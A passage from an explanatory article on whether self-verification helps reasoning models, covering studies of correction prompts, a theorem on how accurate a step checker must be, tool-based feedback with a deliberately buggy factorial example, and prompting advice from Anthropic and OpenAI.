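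They then tried to produce more of them in 62 cases where R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off after that answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to find the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened with a different choice, and adjust its strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 (69%) right.

This recovery rate is high, but the experimenters chose only answers they knew to be wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often the prompt spoils right answers. R1 got 87% of the AIME problems in the study right. At that accuracy, a check that recovers 69% of errors produces no net gain if it spoils about 10% of right answers. A prompt that tells the model to explain its failure could easily spoil that many, because it implies that the answer was wrong. A plain second attempt would also have solved some of the 62 problems,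 so the instructions may not account for all of the recoveries.

Newer models may check their work better. Chen and colleagues found that self-monitoring made up a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones in MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, but not in R1. MiniMax-M2's solutions still rarely mentioned the causes of errors.

There is little evidence on whether adding another self-check helps a reasoning model. Tie and colleagues report that reasoning models gain little from added correction methods and take much longer with them, but their example is DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model in the sense used here. They also report that DeepSeek R1 kept improving through repeated refinement. Stav and colleagues found smaller gains for their strongest models, which suggests that the benefit is limited, at least when the first answer is already good.

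### How accurate a checker must be

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* that a checker can be quite poor and still help. Their theorem covers a simplified problem that takes n steps, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The model proposes a step, checks it, and tries again if the check rejects it.

Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, e₋ the share of right steps that the check rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. Without checking, the model solves the problem with probability μⁿ. With checking, the probability that an accepted step is right is

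$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is greater than μ whenever 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊, that is, whenever the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. The theorem therefore requires only that the two error rates add up to less than 100%. The table applies the formula to a ten-step problem in which 90% of proposed steps are right.

| Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Problems solved | Steps proposed |
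|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | No checking | 35% | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 89% | 11.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 51% | 13.0 |
| 20% | 90% | 31% | 12.3 |

The result may be consistent with the finding that self-checks often hurt accurate models, because the two methods handle rejected answers differently. In Yu and colleagues' scheme, the model makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, and an accurate model's fresh attempt is usually right. If a model is right 95% of the time, and its check rejects 10% of right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, the scheme raises its accuracy to about 97%. In an ordinary self-check, the model still sees its rejected answer and a request to improve it, and may switch to a different, wrong one.

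The theorem also assumes unlimited attempts, each equally likely to succeed. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, and a rejection may mean that the problem is hard for the model. Yu and colleagues show that in these cases the check must reject fewer correct steps to be useful.

They trained transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters to multiply and solve Sudokus, then tested the scheme on them. Checking raised the larger models' accuracy on hard problems but not the smallest models', partly because one of the smallest rejected too many correct steps. Learning to label steps as right or wrong also made some models more accurate when they did no checking, much as Kang and colleagues saw first answers improve.

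Reinforcement learning then made the small models reject fewer right steps but accept more wrong ones. They became more lenient without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Rejecting a right step wastes an attempt, and attempts were limited in training, so training rewarded leniency. If the same happens in large models, it would help explain why most of their checks confirm the work they are checking.

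### Checks that bring in new information

In the methods described so far, the model judges its work by reading or recalculating. Other methods use external feedback. CRITIC, a method from 2023, has the model send parts of its answer to tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and then revise the answer based on the results. Reflexion, from the same year, has the model write a note about why an attempt failed and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. The model writes the note itself, but it can learn that the attempt failed from an outside source, such as a game or a software test.

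Feedback has to be informative enough for a model to fix its errors. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of code repair in which strong models could not fix their programs when shown the test cases without the expected results.

A coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, can get such feedback by itself. In advice from 2025, Anthropic suggests asking for a function that calculates a factorial and adding that the model should verify it for n = 0, 1, 5 and 10 before finishing. (The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by definition.) Suppose the agent writes this:

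```python
def factorial(n):
    result = n
    for i in range(1, n):
        result = result * i
    return result
```

If the agent only rereads the function, it will find a loop that multiplies the right numbers and may well conclude that the code is correct. Rereading draws on the same knowledge and habits that produced the code.

If the agent runs the four tests instead, Python prints 0, 1, 120 and 3628800. The first value should be 1. The model now has that 0 in the text it reads, and the 0 comes from running the code, so it doesn't depend on what the model expected the code to do. The agent can trace the error to the line `result = n`, start from 1 instead, multiply by every number up to n, and run the tests again. Python then prints 1, 1, 120 and 3628800.

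If the model has no tools, the same prompt produces a different kind of check. Anthropic's advice also mentions running through test cases in the model's thinking, which means the model predicts what the code would print instead of running it. This is more demanding than rereading and may well catch this error, but it is still a self-check, and a model that misreads the loop may also predict its output wrongly.

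Running a test still depends partly on the model's judgment, because someone has to decide what the right output is. If the agent wrongly believed that the factorial of 0 is 0, its test would pass. Tests also cover only the cases someone thought of. The repaired function returns 1 for −3 when it should report an error, and none of the four tests would reveal this. This may partly explain why the terminal agents in the 2026 study missed so many of their wrong solutions.

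### What the developers advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend checks, increasingly ones that rely on tests and evidence. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic advises having the agent show its test output instead of just stating that it succeeded. A user can also set a goal for a session, and a separate evaluator checks after every turn whether the agent has met it. For long unsupervised tasks, Anthropic's 2025 guidance recommends giving Claude verification tools, such as software that operates a web page the way a user would.

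Anthropic also warns about too much checking. Its general prompting guide lists over-verification among the behaviors to manage in Claude Opus 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks longer than users want, the guide suggests telling the model not to revisit decisions unless new information directly contradicts its reasoning. It also suggests telling Claude to reflect carefully after receiving tool results. These instructions are compatible because a tool result, unlike a second look at the same reasoning, provides new information.

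OpenAI's advice has moved in a similar direction. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and including validation loops, in which the model tests its work and fixes what fails. For coding agents, OpenAI advises specifying which tests to run and what counts as acceptable work. *Using GPT-5.6*, written for the generation before GPT-6, suggests letting the model run harmless tests without permission. In pro mode, where the model does extra work before answering, users don't need to tell it to "think harder".

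The same guide includes one of the few measurements behind this kind of advice. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. OpenAI removed many kinds of repeated instructions and examples, so the figures don't isolate the effect of telling a model to check its work. They do suggest that repeating such an instruction is more likely to hurt than help. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests.
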